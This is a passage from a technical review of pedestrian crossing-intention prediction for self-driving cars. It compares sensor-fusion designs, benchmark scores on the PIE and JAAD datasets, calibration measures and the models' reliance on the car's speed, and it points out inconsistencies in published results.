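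Suppose the woman takes a step forward while looking at her phone. The image branch gives a crossing probability of 0.3 and the motion branch gives 0.8. If engineers trust the image branch a little more, they might weight the two scores 0.6 and 0.4:

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50$$

The result, 0.50, is exactly on the usual threshold. Two branches that both gave 0.50 would produce the same result, so a planner that receives only this number cannot tell conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

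An average also can't be higher than its highest input. If both branches give a probability of 0.7, the average is 0.7. If the branches used independent evidence, and crossing and not crossing were equally likely beforehand, the odds would multiply to 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of 0.84. In practice the evidence overlaps, since a step forward changes both the image and the box, so a sensible estimate would usually be between 0.7 and 0.84.

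With fixed weights, raising the motion score by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the result, whatever the image shows. Layers that work on joined features can learn that a step forward matters more when the woman is watching the traffic than when she is looking at her phone. Score fusion can still improve accuracy, as it does in GLANCE-LT, which adds the scores of two models.

### Reasons for and against joining late

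Late fusion lets engineers train each branch separately, on data that suits it. Landry and Akhloufi first trained part of TrajFusionNet to predict the pedestrian's next boxes and the ego-vehicle's next speeds, a task that needs no crossing labels. PIE has 49,527 training sequences for this task, but only 4,770 for crossing prediction. They then froze the trained branches and trained only the layers that join them.

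Separate branches are also easier to replace or remove. Landry and Akhloufi timed Yang and colleagues' model on a consumer graphics card. The network ran in under 3 milliseconds, but preparing its pose and segmentation inputs took another 190, including 157 for segmentation. If that is too slow, an engineer could remove the segmentation branch from a late-fusion model and retrain only the final layers, whereas an early-fusion GRU would need retraining from the start.

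Bieshaar and colleagues designed a system in which vehicles, cameras at junctions, and the phones of pedestrians and cyclists exchange information, and any of them can join or drop out at any time. Each can send features or a finished forecast, such as the probability that a cyclist is about to start moving. Finished forecasts are easier to combine when the senders keep changing, because any number of them can be averaged, while layers trained on joined features need the same inputs every time. The system also attaches a measure of uncertainty to each forecast, which could determine its weight in the average.

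A system that keeps running without one of its sources may still be wrong. If the camera fails in the example above, only the motion score of 0.8 remains, and a borderline case becomes a fairly confident prediction of crossing.

Early fusion makes it harder to discount a bad source. *Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences* (2026) describes a model that joins four sources into one list of 5,120 numbers. The model was built to recognize human activities, not for traffic. The paper acknowledges that, as a result of this joining, the model cannot attend to each source separately. It also warns that skeleton estimates can fail at long range, in crowds or when something hides the person. These conditions are all common on city streets. The paper suggests giving unreliable sources less weight.

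The main argument against late fusion is that it combines the sources only after each branch has summarized the whole observation window. If the woman leans forward in the same frame in which the ego-vehicle starts to brake, an early-fusion GRU receives both changes together. In late fusion, one summary may record that she leaned forward and another that the car braked, but the final layers can connect the two events only if both summaries also preserve the timing. Early fusion keeps the timing but makes learning harder, because the speed is one number among 553 and the network has to learn its importance from a few thousand examples.

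### The comparison by Yang and colleagues

In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested these arguments on crossing prediction. Their own model uses hybrid fusion, with a non-visual branch and a visual branch. In the non-visual branch, one GRU reads the pose, a second adds the bounding box and a third adds the ego-vehicle's speed. This order runs from the most complex source to the simplest, so speed has the most direct effect on the output. An attention block then condenses the 16 states into one list.

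In the visual branch, the image crop and a segmentation of the whole scene each go through an image network, a GRU and an attention block before the model joins them. A last attention block combines the two branches, and a final layer outputs the prediction.

Yang and colleagues also built early, late and hierarchical versions with the same five sources and the same image network. They trained and tested all four on both versions of JAAD:

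| Fusion type | Full JAAD: accuracy | AUC | F1 | Behaviour subset: accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Late | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.56 | **0.64** | **0.59** | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid | **0.83** | **0.82** | **0.63** | 0.62 | 0.54 | **0.74** |

Yang and colleagues conclude that hybrid fusion performed best. On full JAAD, it had the highest accuracy, AUC, F1 and precision, but late and hierarchical fusion had higher recall, 0.84 compared with 0.81. For every 100 people who crossed, late fusion missed 16 and raised about 111 false alarms, while hybrid fusion missed 19 and raised about 78. The better choice depends on how the planner responds to an alarm.

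On the behaviour subset, late fusion had the best accuracy and AUC, and hybrid fusion had the best F1. Hierarchical fusion, which came second on full JAAD, ranked pedestrians no better than chance. Even the best results on this subset are poor. A later model from Li and Müller labelled practically every test sample "crossing" and was right 63% of the time, which suggests that about 63% of the samples end in a crossing. Always predicting "crossing" would then give an F1 of 0.77, higher than any of the four versions achieved.

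Because the ranking changes with the subset and the measure, it cannot establish that one type of fusion is best in general. It can still show that a particular network did better on a particular test, if the gap is larger than chance would produce. Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the likely size of chance differences has to be estimated from other work. Li, Zhong and Müller (2025), in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*, trained a different crossing network five times with different random seeds, and its F1 on full JAAD had a standard deviation of 0.027. If Yang and colleagues' networks vary by a similar amount, the gap of 0.04 between hierarchical and hybrid fusion could easily arise between two runs of the same network. The gap of 0.11 between early and hybrid fusion is much harder to attribute to chance.

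The type of fusion may not have caused that larger gap, though. The hybrid version also has more capacity, with five GRUs and four attention blocks, while the early version has one of each.

Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with an image network that processes several frames at once. On full JAAD, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller, with F1 scores of 0.51 for early, 0.54 for late and 0.55 for hierarchical fusion. On the behaviour subset, the three scores were within 0.01 of one another. They did not test a hybrid version with this network, so the hybrid's advantage rests on one set of results. Newer models score higher than all four versions. ADAPT, for example, reaches an F1 of 0.76 on full JAAD, according to Rahman and colleagues.

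### Wayformer

*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger comparison, run at the self-driving company Waymo. The models predict the paths of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists from each road user's past movement, the movement of its neighbours, nearby road segments and the state of traffic lights. They do not use camera images, so they miss visual cues from pedestrians, as the researchers acknowledge.

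In early fusion, Wayformer converts each item, such as a road segment or a neighbour's position at one moment, into its own list of a fixed length, rather than using a single long list per frame. One transformer then compares all the items with one another, so the sources mix from the first layer, but attention can still weight each item separately. In late fusion, each source has its own transformer, and the sources are combined only in the part of the network that produces the paths. In Wayformer, hierarchical fusion means separate transformers followed by a shared one, whereas Yang and colleagues add the sources one at a time.

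Nayakanti and colleagues trained models with 0.3 to 20 million parameters on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each of the dataset's 1.1 million examples contains one second of past movement and eight seconds of future movement. Each model predicted six paths, and the score was the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six.

The best type of fusion depended on the time available for each prediction. Late fusion gave the lowest error for models that ran in up to 16 milliseconds, and hierarchical fusion did better between 16 and 32. Above 32 milliseconds, early fusion matched hierarchical fusion. These limits apply to the graphics processor used in 2022, and faster hardware would shift them.

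Late fusion is fast because it computes fewer attention scores. With four sources of 100 items each, separate transformers compute 4 × 100² = 40,000 scores per layer and head, while a shared one computes 400² = 160,000. When Nayakanti and colleagues compared models by number of parameters instead of running time, early fusion was best among small models, but the type of fusion made much less difference as the models grew.

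They also tried shortening the list of items in the first layer, which made all three types of fusion 2 to 16 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy. Early and hierarchical fusion still gave the best predictions. Speed is therefore a weaker reason for late fusion than it seemed in the first comparison.

Nayakanti and colleagues chose early fusion for their benchmark entries because it performed as well as hierarchical fusion and was simpler to build. The entries beat earlier models on Waymo's benchmark, with an average error of 0.545 metres against 0.556 for the closest competitor. But the entries also combined the outputs of several decoders, and none used late fusion, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of fusion.

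Early fusion came last on most of Yang and colleagues' measures on the full JAAD dataset, but was among the best methods in Wayformer. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. JAAD has fewer than 3,000 pedestrians, so a network has few examples for learning how the sources interact. Wayformer also keeps the items separate, and its inputs are already compact descriptions of the scene, so a few numbers about speed are not outweighed by hundreds about appearance. Vehicle researchers continued to use all three types of fusion. *Words in Motion* (2024), which examines the internal states of motion models, worked with one model of each type.

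### Other ways to join the sources

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 keep the stage at which the sources are combined and change only the method for combining them. The most informative is by Li, Zhong and Müller, whose network, MFT, uses bounding boxes, the ego-vehicle's motion, labels for the pedestrian's behaviour, such as gaze and gestures, and labels for the surroundings, such as crosswalks and traffic lights. A transformer condenses each source into a summary. The network then shares information among the summaries, returns each to its own source for a second pass, and combines them in a final attention step. The inputs all come from the datasets' annotations, so the scores don't reflect perception errors.

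Replacing the final attention step with a plain average lowered MFT's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.70 on the behaviour subset, from 0.93 to 0.91 on full JAAD and from 0.90 to 0.89 on PIE, but raised AUC on all three test sets by two to five points. The averaging version was better at ranking crossers above non-crossers, but more of its scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold. A different threshold might have recovered the lost accuracy.

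Landry and Akhloufi made the opposite change to TrajFusionNet, adding self-attention between the two branches, where the model normally uses ordinary layers. Accuracy, AUC and F1 stayed the same on PIE and fell by one to four points on the two versions of JAAD. Rahman and colleagues replaced ADAPT's learned weights between close-up and whole-scene features with fixed ones, and its scores fell by one or two points. This is again weak evidence because the paper's tables don't match. None of these results strongly supports using attention to join sources.

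### Removing a source

Removing a source can answer two different questions. If researchers retrain the network without it, they learn whether the source is worth having. If they remove it from a network that has already been trained, they learn what would happen if it failed on the road. Li, Zhong and Müller removed up to three of MFT's four sources, but do not say whether they retrained the network each time. Some of their results were:

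| Sources | Behaviour subset: accuracy | AUC | Full JAAD: accuracy | AUC | PIE: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| No behaviour labels | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| No ego-vehicle motion | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| No surroundings | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Boxes only | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

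Removing one source lowered accuracy by two to seven points, and removing three lowered it by 14 to 21. AUC sometimes rose when a source was missing. On PIE, the increases of three and four points were close to the standard deviation of 0.031 between runs of the full model. On the behaviour subset, removing the surroundings raised AUC by seven points, but recall fell from 0.86 to 0.53. The network still ranked pedestrians well, but its scores were so much lower that it missed almost half of those who crossed. A vehicle that loses a source may therefore need a new decision threshold.

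On PIE, the ego-vehicle's motion was the most important input. Landry and Akhloufi found the same with TrajFusionNet, whose accuracy on PIE fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when they removed the ego-vehicle's speed. Speed may help partly because some drivers had already slowed down for the pedestrian.

Li and Müller tested P-MFNet with only images and with only motion data. On the behaviour subset, the motion-only version labelled almost everyone as crossing, and its AUC was 0.50. On full JAAD, it was less accurate than the complete model (0.81 against 0.89) but identified more of the pedestrians who crossed (78% against 63%). Adding images removed many false alarms, but the model then missed more pedestrians who crossed. Li and Müller conclude that images contribute more than motion data, which is true of accuracy but not of recall on full JAAD.

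In *MTF-Net*, Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added sources instead of removing them. Their late-fusion model reached an F1 of 0.83 on PIE with boxes and pose, 0.87 with the image crop as well, and 0.90 with the whole scene. They credit these results to their fusion method but, like Wang and colleagues in their work on planning, do not compare types of fusion. The gains show that the extra sources contain useful information, but an early-fusion version might have gained just as much.

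### When a source is unreliable

On the road, a source is more likely to deteriorate than to vanish completely. A parked van may hide the woman for a few frames, or the tracker may put her box in the wrong place. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) addresses this with a model that uses only bounding boxes and the ego-vehicle's speed. When something blocks the view, a diffusion model reconstructs the missing motion features before the prediction step. A diffusion model is a network that generates data by gradually removing noise. Predictions became significantly worse without the reconstruction, and adding more noise to the inputs also made them worse.

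The car's speed alone gave the lowest accuracy of the inputs tested, and the paper concludes that speed is only weakly connected to crossing. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the strong link between the two in the PIE samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba counted.

This experiment shows the value of repairing a damaged source, but it does not test whether late fusion handles damage better than early fusion. A direct test would train both types on the same sources, then blank or distort one source at a time without retraining. It should also include an early-fusion model trained with randomly blanked sources, since that might handle damage just as well.

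Late fusion tolerates a fault in one source best when the others still work, but in pedestrian-crossing models the sources often share a sensor. Six of P-MFNet's seven inputs come from the same camera: the bounding box, pose, image crop, segmentation and two depth maps. Low sun or a dirty lens could degrade all six at once, leaving only the ego-vehicle's speed unaffected.

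## Accuracy for pedestrians on recorded video

Most published scores for crossing prediction come from a benchmark that Kotseruba and colleagues released in 2021. It standardised the data, observation window and measures so that researchers could compare models on the same task. On PIE, the best accuracy has since risen from 0.87 to 0.92. Scores on the behaviour subset of JAAD are much lower, and models trained on one dataset usually do badly on another.

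### The 2021 benchmark

The benchmark's samples are 16-frame windows from each pedestrian's recording, ending one to two seconds, or 30 to 60 frames, before the event. Neighbouring windows overlap by 60% on PIE and 80% on JAAD, according to *Learning Trajectory-Conditioned Relations to Predict Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2023).

On JAAD, the windows start three frames apart, and one pedestrian can supply up to 11 of them. On PIE, one pedestrian can supply up to six. Because these windows are nearly identical, one unusual pedestrian can cause 11 errors on JAAD, and a thousand test windows provide far less independent evidence than a thousand different pedestrians would.

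Researchers train on three of PIE's six sets of recordings (880 pedestrians), tune on two (243) and test on the last (719). For JAAD, the benchmark uses 177 clips for training, 29 for tuning and 117 for testing. It leaves out the other 23 because of low resolution, bad weather or darkness (Lorenzo, Parra Alonso and colleagues, *CAPformer*, 2021). Landry and Akhloufi note that PIE contains only clear weather, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about rain or night driving.

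Kotseruba and colleagues also introduced a late-fusion model, PCPA (Pedestrian Crossing Prediction with Attention). One image network processes the whole stack of image crops, while three separate GRUs process the bounding boxes, the body pose and the ego-vehicle's speed. Temporal attention condenses each GRU's output, and a final attention step weights the four sources.

The table compares PCPA with four later models. PIT (2023) is a transformer that models interactions between the pedestrian, the vehicle and the surroundings, and RAIDN (2024) combines a transformer with a graph network. Rahman and colleagues compiled most of the scores for their paper on ADAPT. The PIE scores for PIT come from *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, and those for RAIDN come from Landry and Akhloufi. The last two rows are calculated from the approximate share of crossers in the test windows.

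| Model | PIE: accuracy / AUC / F1 | Behaviour subset: accuracy / AUC / F1 | Full JAAD: accuracy / AUC / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPA (2021) | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.52 |
| Yang and colleagues (2021) | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.63 |
| PIT (2023) | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.66 |
| RAIDN (2024) | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
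| ADAPT (2026) | 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.76 |
| Always "crossing" | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.50 / 0.31 |
| Always "not crossing" | 0.72 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.38 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.50 / 0 |

On PIE, ADAPT misclassifies about 8% of the windows and PCPA about 13%. RAIDN had already reached ADAPT's accuracy before 2025, with a higher F1. Rahman and colleagues describe ADAPT as better than earlier models on PIE, but they leave RAIDN out of that comparison, although they include it in the one for JAAD. They also wrongly claim that ADAPT has the best AUC on full JAAD, where their table gives 0.87 for PIT and 0.85 for ADAPT.

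The PIE comparison also lists F1 scores of 0.92 for MTMGN and 0.91 for Dual-STGAT, far above the other models. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for these two models are consistent with each other only if roughly 70 to 80% of the test windows end in a crossing. About 28% actually do, so the two F1 scores probably measure how well the models recognize people who do not cross.

### Comparison with a fixed answer

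A useful minimum standard for a trained model is a program that ignores the video and always outputs "crossing". Such a program would be useless in a car, because the car would brake for every pedestrian. In the JAAD behaviour subset, 72% of the pedestrians cross, so the program would have an accuracy and a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84. Every model in the table has a lower F1 on that subset.

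The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the test windows contain a smaller share of crossers than the whole subset. The papers rarely give that share, but it can be worked out from a model's accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$. If a share $p$ of the windows end in a crossing, the model misses $p(1-R)$ of all windows and raises false alarms on $pR(1-P)/P$. Together these are all its errors, so

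$$p = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R(1-P)/P}$$

The model of Yang and colleagues has an accuracy of 0.62, a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.85, which implies that the share of crossers is 0.38 / (0.15 + 0.46) = 0.62. The same calculation gives a share between 0.59 and 0.64 for nine of the twelve models in Rahman and colleagues' JAAD comparison. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) reports 402 crossers among the 648 pedestrians in this subset, or 62%.

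When 62% of pedestrians cross, a rule that always predicts crossing has an accuracy of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.77. PCPA does worse on both measures. RAIDN is more accurate than the rule but has a lower F1. Only PIT and ADAPT beat the rule on both.

However, ADAPT's lead is uncertain. Its scores imply that about 70% of its test windows end in a crossing, or at least 67% after allowing for rounding. At 70%, always predicting a crossing would give an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82, so ADAPT would be ahead by only 0.04 and 0.01. Either Rahman and colleagues tested on a different set of windows or at least one of the published scores is wrong.

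AUC is more informative here because always giving the same answer yields an AUC of 0.50. ADAPT's 0.70 is clearly better, but it still makes many errors on people near the road, who matter most to a driver.

The training data may add to the difficulty. Lorenzo and colleagues count 1,760 crossing and 374 non-crossing windows in JAAD's behaviour subset. Their total for PIE equals the size of PIE's training set, so the JAAD counts probably describe training data too. If so, 82% of the training windows end in a crossing, compared with 62% of the test windows. A model that learns this proportion will predict "crossing" too often unless the training compensates, as ADAPT's does by giving the rarer class more weight.

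The difference arises because the clips chosen for training and testing contain different mixes of people, not because of how much the windows overlap. *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) used 50% overlap on JAAD and got 807 crossing windows out of 3,955, or 20%. Lorenzo and colleagues' counts for the full dataset, with 80% overlap, give the same percentage.

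On full JAAD, always answering "not crossing" is the better standard of accuracy, and PCPA falls short of it, with 0.77 against 0.82.

### Different scores for the same model

PCPA's reported scores vary depending on who ran the model. Lorenzo and colleagues list both the original benchmark's scores and those from their own run of the released code. Landry and Akhloufi report lower scores, possibly because they appear to have trained the model on PIE and JAAD together.

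| Source of the PCPA scores | PIE: F1 / AUC | Behaviour subset: F1 / AUC | Full JAAD: F1 / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.86 |
| Lorenzo and colleagues' run | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.78 |
| Rahman and colleagues' table | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.79 |
| Landry and Akhloufi's run | 0.69 / 0.80 | – | 0.50 / 0.76 |

The apparent progress since PCPA depends on which of its reported scores is used as the baseline. On full JAAD, ADAPT's AUC of 0.85 is well above the 0.79 that Rahman and colleagues list for PCPA, but slightly below the 0.86 originally reported. PCPA's original F1 score of 0.68 is higher than those of PIT and RAIDN, which were published two and three years later.

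Some of the variation comes from the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. When Lorenzo and colleagues ran PCPA on PIE a second time with a different random seed, its F1 was 0.79 instead of 0.74. One of their own small models had an F1 of about 0.75 and an AUC of 0.84 with the seed they used for their comparison, but 0.81 and 0.92 with another. They suspect the datasets are too small for stable results.

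Rahman and colleagues' scores for ADAPT on the behaviour subset are also inconsistent. The AUC is 0.73 in the abstract, 0.70 in the comparison with other models, and 0.72 in the experiment that replaces parts of the network. F1 is 0.83 in the comparison and 0.79 in the experiment. A lead of one or two points over an earlier model is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

### Testing on a different dataset

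A car will encounter streets that don't appear in its training data, so Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven models on one dataset and tested them on another, using PIE, the JAAD behaviour subset and full JAAD. The models ranged from networks that receive only the last frame to PCPA. The researchers removed the ego-vehicle's speed from all inputs because JAAD has no measured speeds.

Every model did worse when trained on one dataset, PIE or JAAD, and tested on the other. Some did worse than random guesses in proportion to the share of crossers. Models trained on full JAAD did well on the behaviour subset, but that subset is part of full JAAD, so this was hardly a test on new data.

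The ranking of the models also changed. General video networks not designed for pedestrians did about as well as specialized models, and no model was clearly the best across the datasets. The advantage of a specialized design on the benchmark may therefore come partly from fitting one dataset's peculiarities. Gesnouin and colleagues point to differences between datasets in lighting, in the size and position of pedestrians in the image, and in how often something hides them.

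Lorenzo and colleagues found a similar drop with a model that used only image crops. When trained on PIE, the model had an average AUC over eight runs of 0.64 on PIE but 0.50 on JAAD, which is no better than chance. Training on both datasets raised the JAAD result to 0.76 and lowered the PIE result slightly, to 0.62. The more varied training data helped, but because it included clips from JAAD, the higher JAAD score is not evidence that the model would work in a third setting.

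### Calibration

A planner can use a crossing probability to decide how hard to brake only if the probability is calibrated. If a calibrated model gives 100 pedestrians a crossing probability of 0.8, about 80 of them will cross. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks the pedestrians, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

Gesnouin and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence, where confidence means the probability of the answer the model chose. For each group $B_m$, they compared the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

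$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model's confidence averages 90% for 60 pedestrians, and it predicts 80% of them correctly. For another 40 pedestrians, its confidence averages 60% and it predicts 65% correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Models with similar AUCs differed widely in calibration. In one test, Gesnouin and colleagues averaged the outputs of three copies of each model, each trained on a different dataset. On full JAAD, the pose-based model SPI-Net had an AUC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.22, while C3D, a general video network, had an AUC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.03. A planner could therefore rely much more on C3D's probabilities, although the two models rank pedestrians almost equally well.

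The researchers then tried several ways to improve calibration in I3D, another general video network. The table gives the average ECE over the three datasets, first for networks tested on the dataset they were trained on, then for the average of the three copies.

| Version of I3D | ECE, same dataset | ECE, average of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.166 | 0.096 |
| First trained on sports videos | 0.074 | 0.077 |
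| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Dropout in the last layer | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Variational last layer | 0.070 | 0.042 |

Training first on a large collection of sports videos more than halved the error on the same dataset. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the results. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant, fitted on validation data, before softmax. It gave the best calibration on familiar data, but its error doubled in the harder test. Only the variational last layer, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one, kept its error below 0.05 in that test.

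These results are only a rough guide to calibration in a new city, because one of the three copies in the harder test had trained on the same dataset as the test clips. Averaging copies that disagree also pulls their probabilities towards the middle, which can change the ECE by itself.

A planner needs calibrated crossing probabilities, and ECE can also hide errors in them that matter for safety. Suppose a model gives "crossing" a probability of 0.8 for 50 people, of whom 30 cross, and "not crossing" a probability of 0.8 for another 50, none of whom cross. Its confidence is 80% and it is right about 80 of the 100 people, so its ECE is zero. But it overestimates the chance of crossing by 20 percentage points in both groups.

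### Predictions up to four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You tested their 2026 system, GLANCE-LT, on predictions four seconds ahead instead of one or two. A longer warning would give a car more time to slow down, but a pedestrian's movement is less informative that early. GLANCE-LT therefore combines a model of movement with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

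The vision-language model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. A program tiles eight of the 16 frames into one picture and draws a red box around the pedestrian in each. The model also receives a text prompt with instructions to predict whether the person will cross two to four seconds later and to check seven cues: head and gaze, waiting, movement, the crossing place, the traffic light, other people, and the ego-vehicle's speed. The prompt gives the speed in a sentence, for example that the car slowed from 23 to 18 km/h over the past half second.

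The model has to answer "yes" or "no". Vinkestijn and You use the probabilities it gives these two words instead of the word it produces:

$$q = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, $q$ is 0.75. The model was also trained on PIE with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

The movement model is either TrEP, a transformer that uses bounding boxes and the ego-vehicle's speed, or PVIM, which also uses the pedestrian's position relative to the car. GLANCE-LT combines its probability $p$ with $q$ by late fusion of scores:

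$$s = \beta p + (1-\beta) q$$

Vinkestijn and You trained all the models on PIE windows two to four seconds before the event, then tested them at one, two, three and four seconds before it. The table gives F1 on PIE, with AUC in brackets.

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.88) | 0.68 (0.87) | 0.62 (0.83) |
| PVIM | 0.73 (0.89) | 0.74 (0.88) | 0.66 (0.84) | 0.64 (0.82) |
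| Vision-language model alone | 0.60 (0.85) | 0.63 (0.86) | 0.58 (0.83) | 0.55 (0.78) |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.78 (0.88) | 0.74 (0.89) | 0.73 (0.89) | 0.66 (0.84) |

GLANCE-LT's F1 falls from 0.78 when predicting one second ahead to 0.66 at four seconds. Crossers make up 27 to 28% of the test windows throughout, so a change in their share does not explain the drop. AUC falls less, from 0.88 to 0.84. At four seconds, the system still ranks most crossers above most non-crossers, but a single threshold separates the two groups less well.

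On its own, the vision-language model is weaker than either movement model, but adding it to TrEP raises F1 at all four horizons, with the largest gain at three seconds (from 0.68 to 0.73). At four seconds, GLANCE-LT leads PVIM by 0.02, a difference that a change of random seed can produce, and Vinkestijn and You trained their vision-language model only once. When combined with TrEP, a version with 8 billion parameters came within 0.02 F1 of the larger one at two to four seconds, so model size seems to matter little.

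The test procedure also favours the combined system slightly. For every model, Vinkestijn and You chose the decision threshold on one half of the test windows and calculated the scores on the other half, repeating this with 20 different splits. They chose $\beta$ the same way. Setting $\beta$ to 1 reproduces TrEP, so this tuning was unlikely to make the combined system score much worse than TrEP. A car in a new city would have no labelled windows from that city to tune on.

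Retraining may have put some of the older models at a disadvantage. In its original paper, TAMformer, a transformer built to predict up to four seconds ahead, used up to 106 frames and had an F1 of 0.65 at four seconds. When Vinkestijn and You retrained it with at most 16 frames, its F1 fell to 0.43 and its accuracy was 0.27, the same scores it would get by always predicting "crossing". Training it a second way raised its F1 to 0.60.

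When tested on the JAAD behaviour subset, the PIE-trained versions of TrEP, PVIM and an older model called VMI had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.56 at three and four seconds, close to chance. A separate network had to estimate the car's speed from the JAAD video, but this probably did not cause the low AUCs, because TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated and measured speeds.

The vision-language model alone had an AUC of 0.57 at three seconds and 0.63 at four. Vinkestijn and You take this as a sign that it generalizes better. The evidence is weak because JAAD has only 59 usable windows at four seconds, about 20 of them with crossers. The standard error of the AUC is therefore about 0.08, so a model close to chance could score 0.63 by luck. Its F1 at four seconds was 0.44, while always answering "crossing" would give 0.51. Adding TrEP reduced the AUC to 0.56.

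### The ego-vehicle's speed

Vinkestijn and You also removed cues from the text one at a time and retrained the vision-language model after each change. These are some of its F1 scores on PIE, without a movement model:

| Cues in the text | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| All except head and gaze | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| All except speed | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
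| Speed only | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| None | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

On PIE, GLANCE-LT's vision-language model depends mainly on a sentence about the car's speed. Removing that sentence lowered F1 at four seconds from 0.55 to 0.38, while removing any other single cue lowered F1 by no more than 0.03. With speed as the only cue, F1 was higher than with all seven cues at every prediction horizon. Vinkestijn and You, however, present GLANCE-LT as a system that recognizes signs of human planning, such as a head turned to the road.

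The F1 scores may exaggerate the dependence on speed. Labeling every pedestrian as crossing would give an F1 of about 0.43 at four seconds, so a threshold tuned for the best F1 should rarely produce 0.38 or 0.31. The search may not have included thresholds low enough to label everyone as crossing. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, and it fell from 0.78 to 0.70 without speed, still a larger drop than removing any other cue caused.

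In 2021, Lorenzo and colleagues had found an even stronger dependence on the car's speed in the PIE dataset. A model that received only speed had an F1 of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.83. Adding the image crop, bounding boxes and pose lowered these scores slightly, to 0.72 and 0.81. No combination of inputs without speed had an F1 above 0.47. They concluded that a model given speed learns how the human driver behaves rather than how to anticipate pedestrians. In their view, an automated vehicle should output speed rather than use it as an input to perception.

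Their short training runs probably understate how well a model can predict from the other inputs. With bounding boxes alone, their model had an F1 of only 0.16. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (Achaji, Moreau and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.83 on PIE with the same single input, so a good score is possible without a speed reading.

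But bounding boxes also reflect the car's speed, since they grow as the car approaches the pedestrian. At 10 metres per second, the box of a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead becomes a third taller in half a second. Leaving out the measured speed therefore does not fully remove the driver's behaviour from the data.

#### Has the driver already reacted?

If the driver has already braked for the pedestrian, the model benefits from the driver's prediction. But the car may instead have stopped for a red light, or the pedestrian may have decided to cross because the car was already moving slowly. Rasouli and Kotseruba's counts of crossings in front of stationary cars fit all three explanations.

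*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* reports the most direct experiment on the use of speed. It tested five trained models, including PCPA, by swapping the car's speed readings between PIE scenes. When scenes with a crossing pedestrian and a slowing car received speeds from scenes with a car at steady speed, AUC fell by 12.8% and F1 by 9.7%. When scenes with a car at steady speed and no crossing received slowing speeds, AUC fell by 7.8% and F1 by 10.3%.

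The pedestrians' behaviour was the same before and after the exchange, so the models were using the car's speed as evidence of crossing. The experiment does not show why the cars had slowed down.

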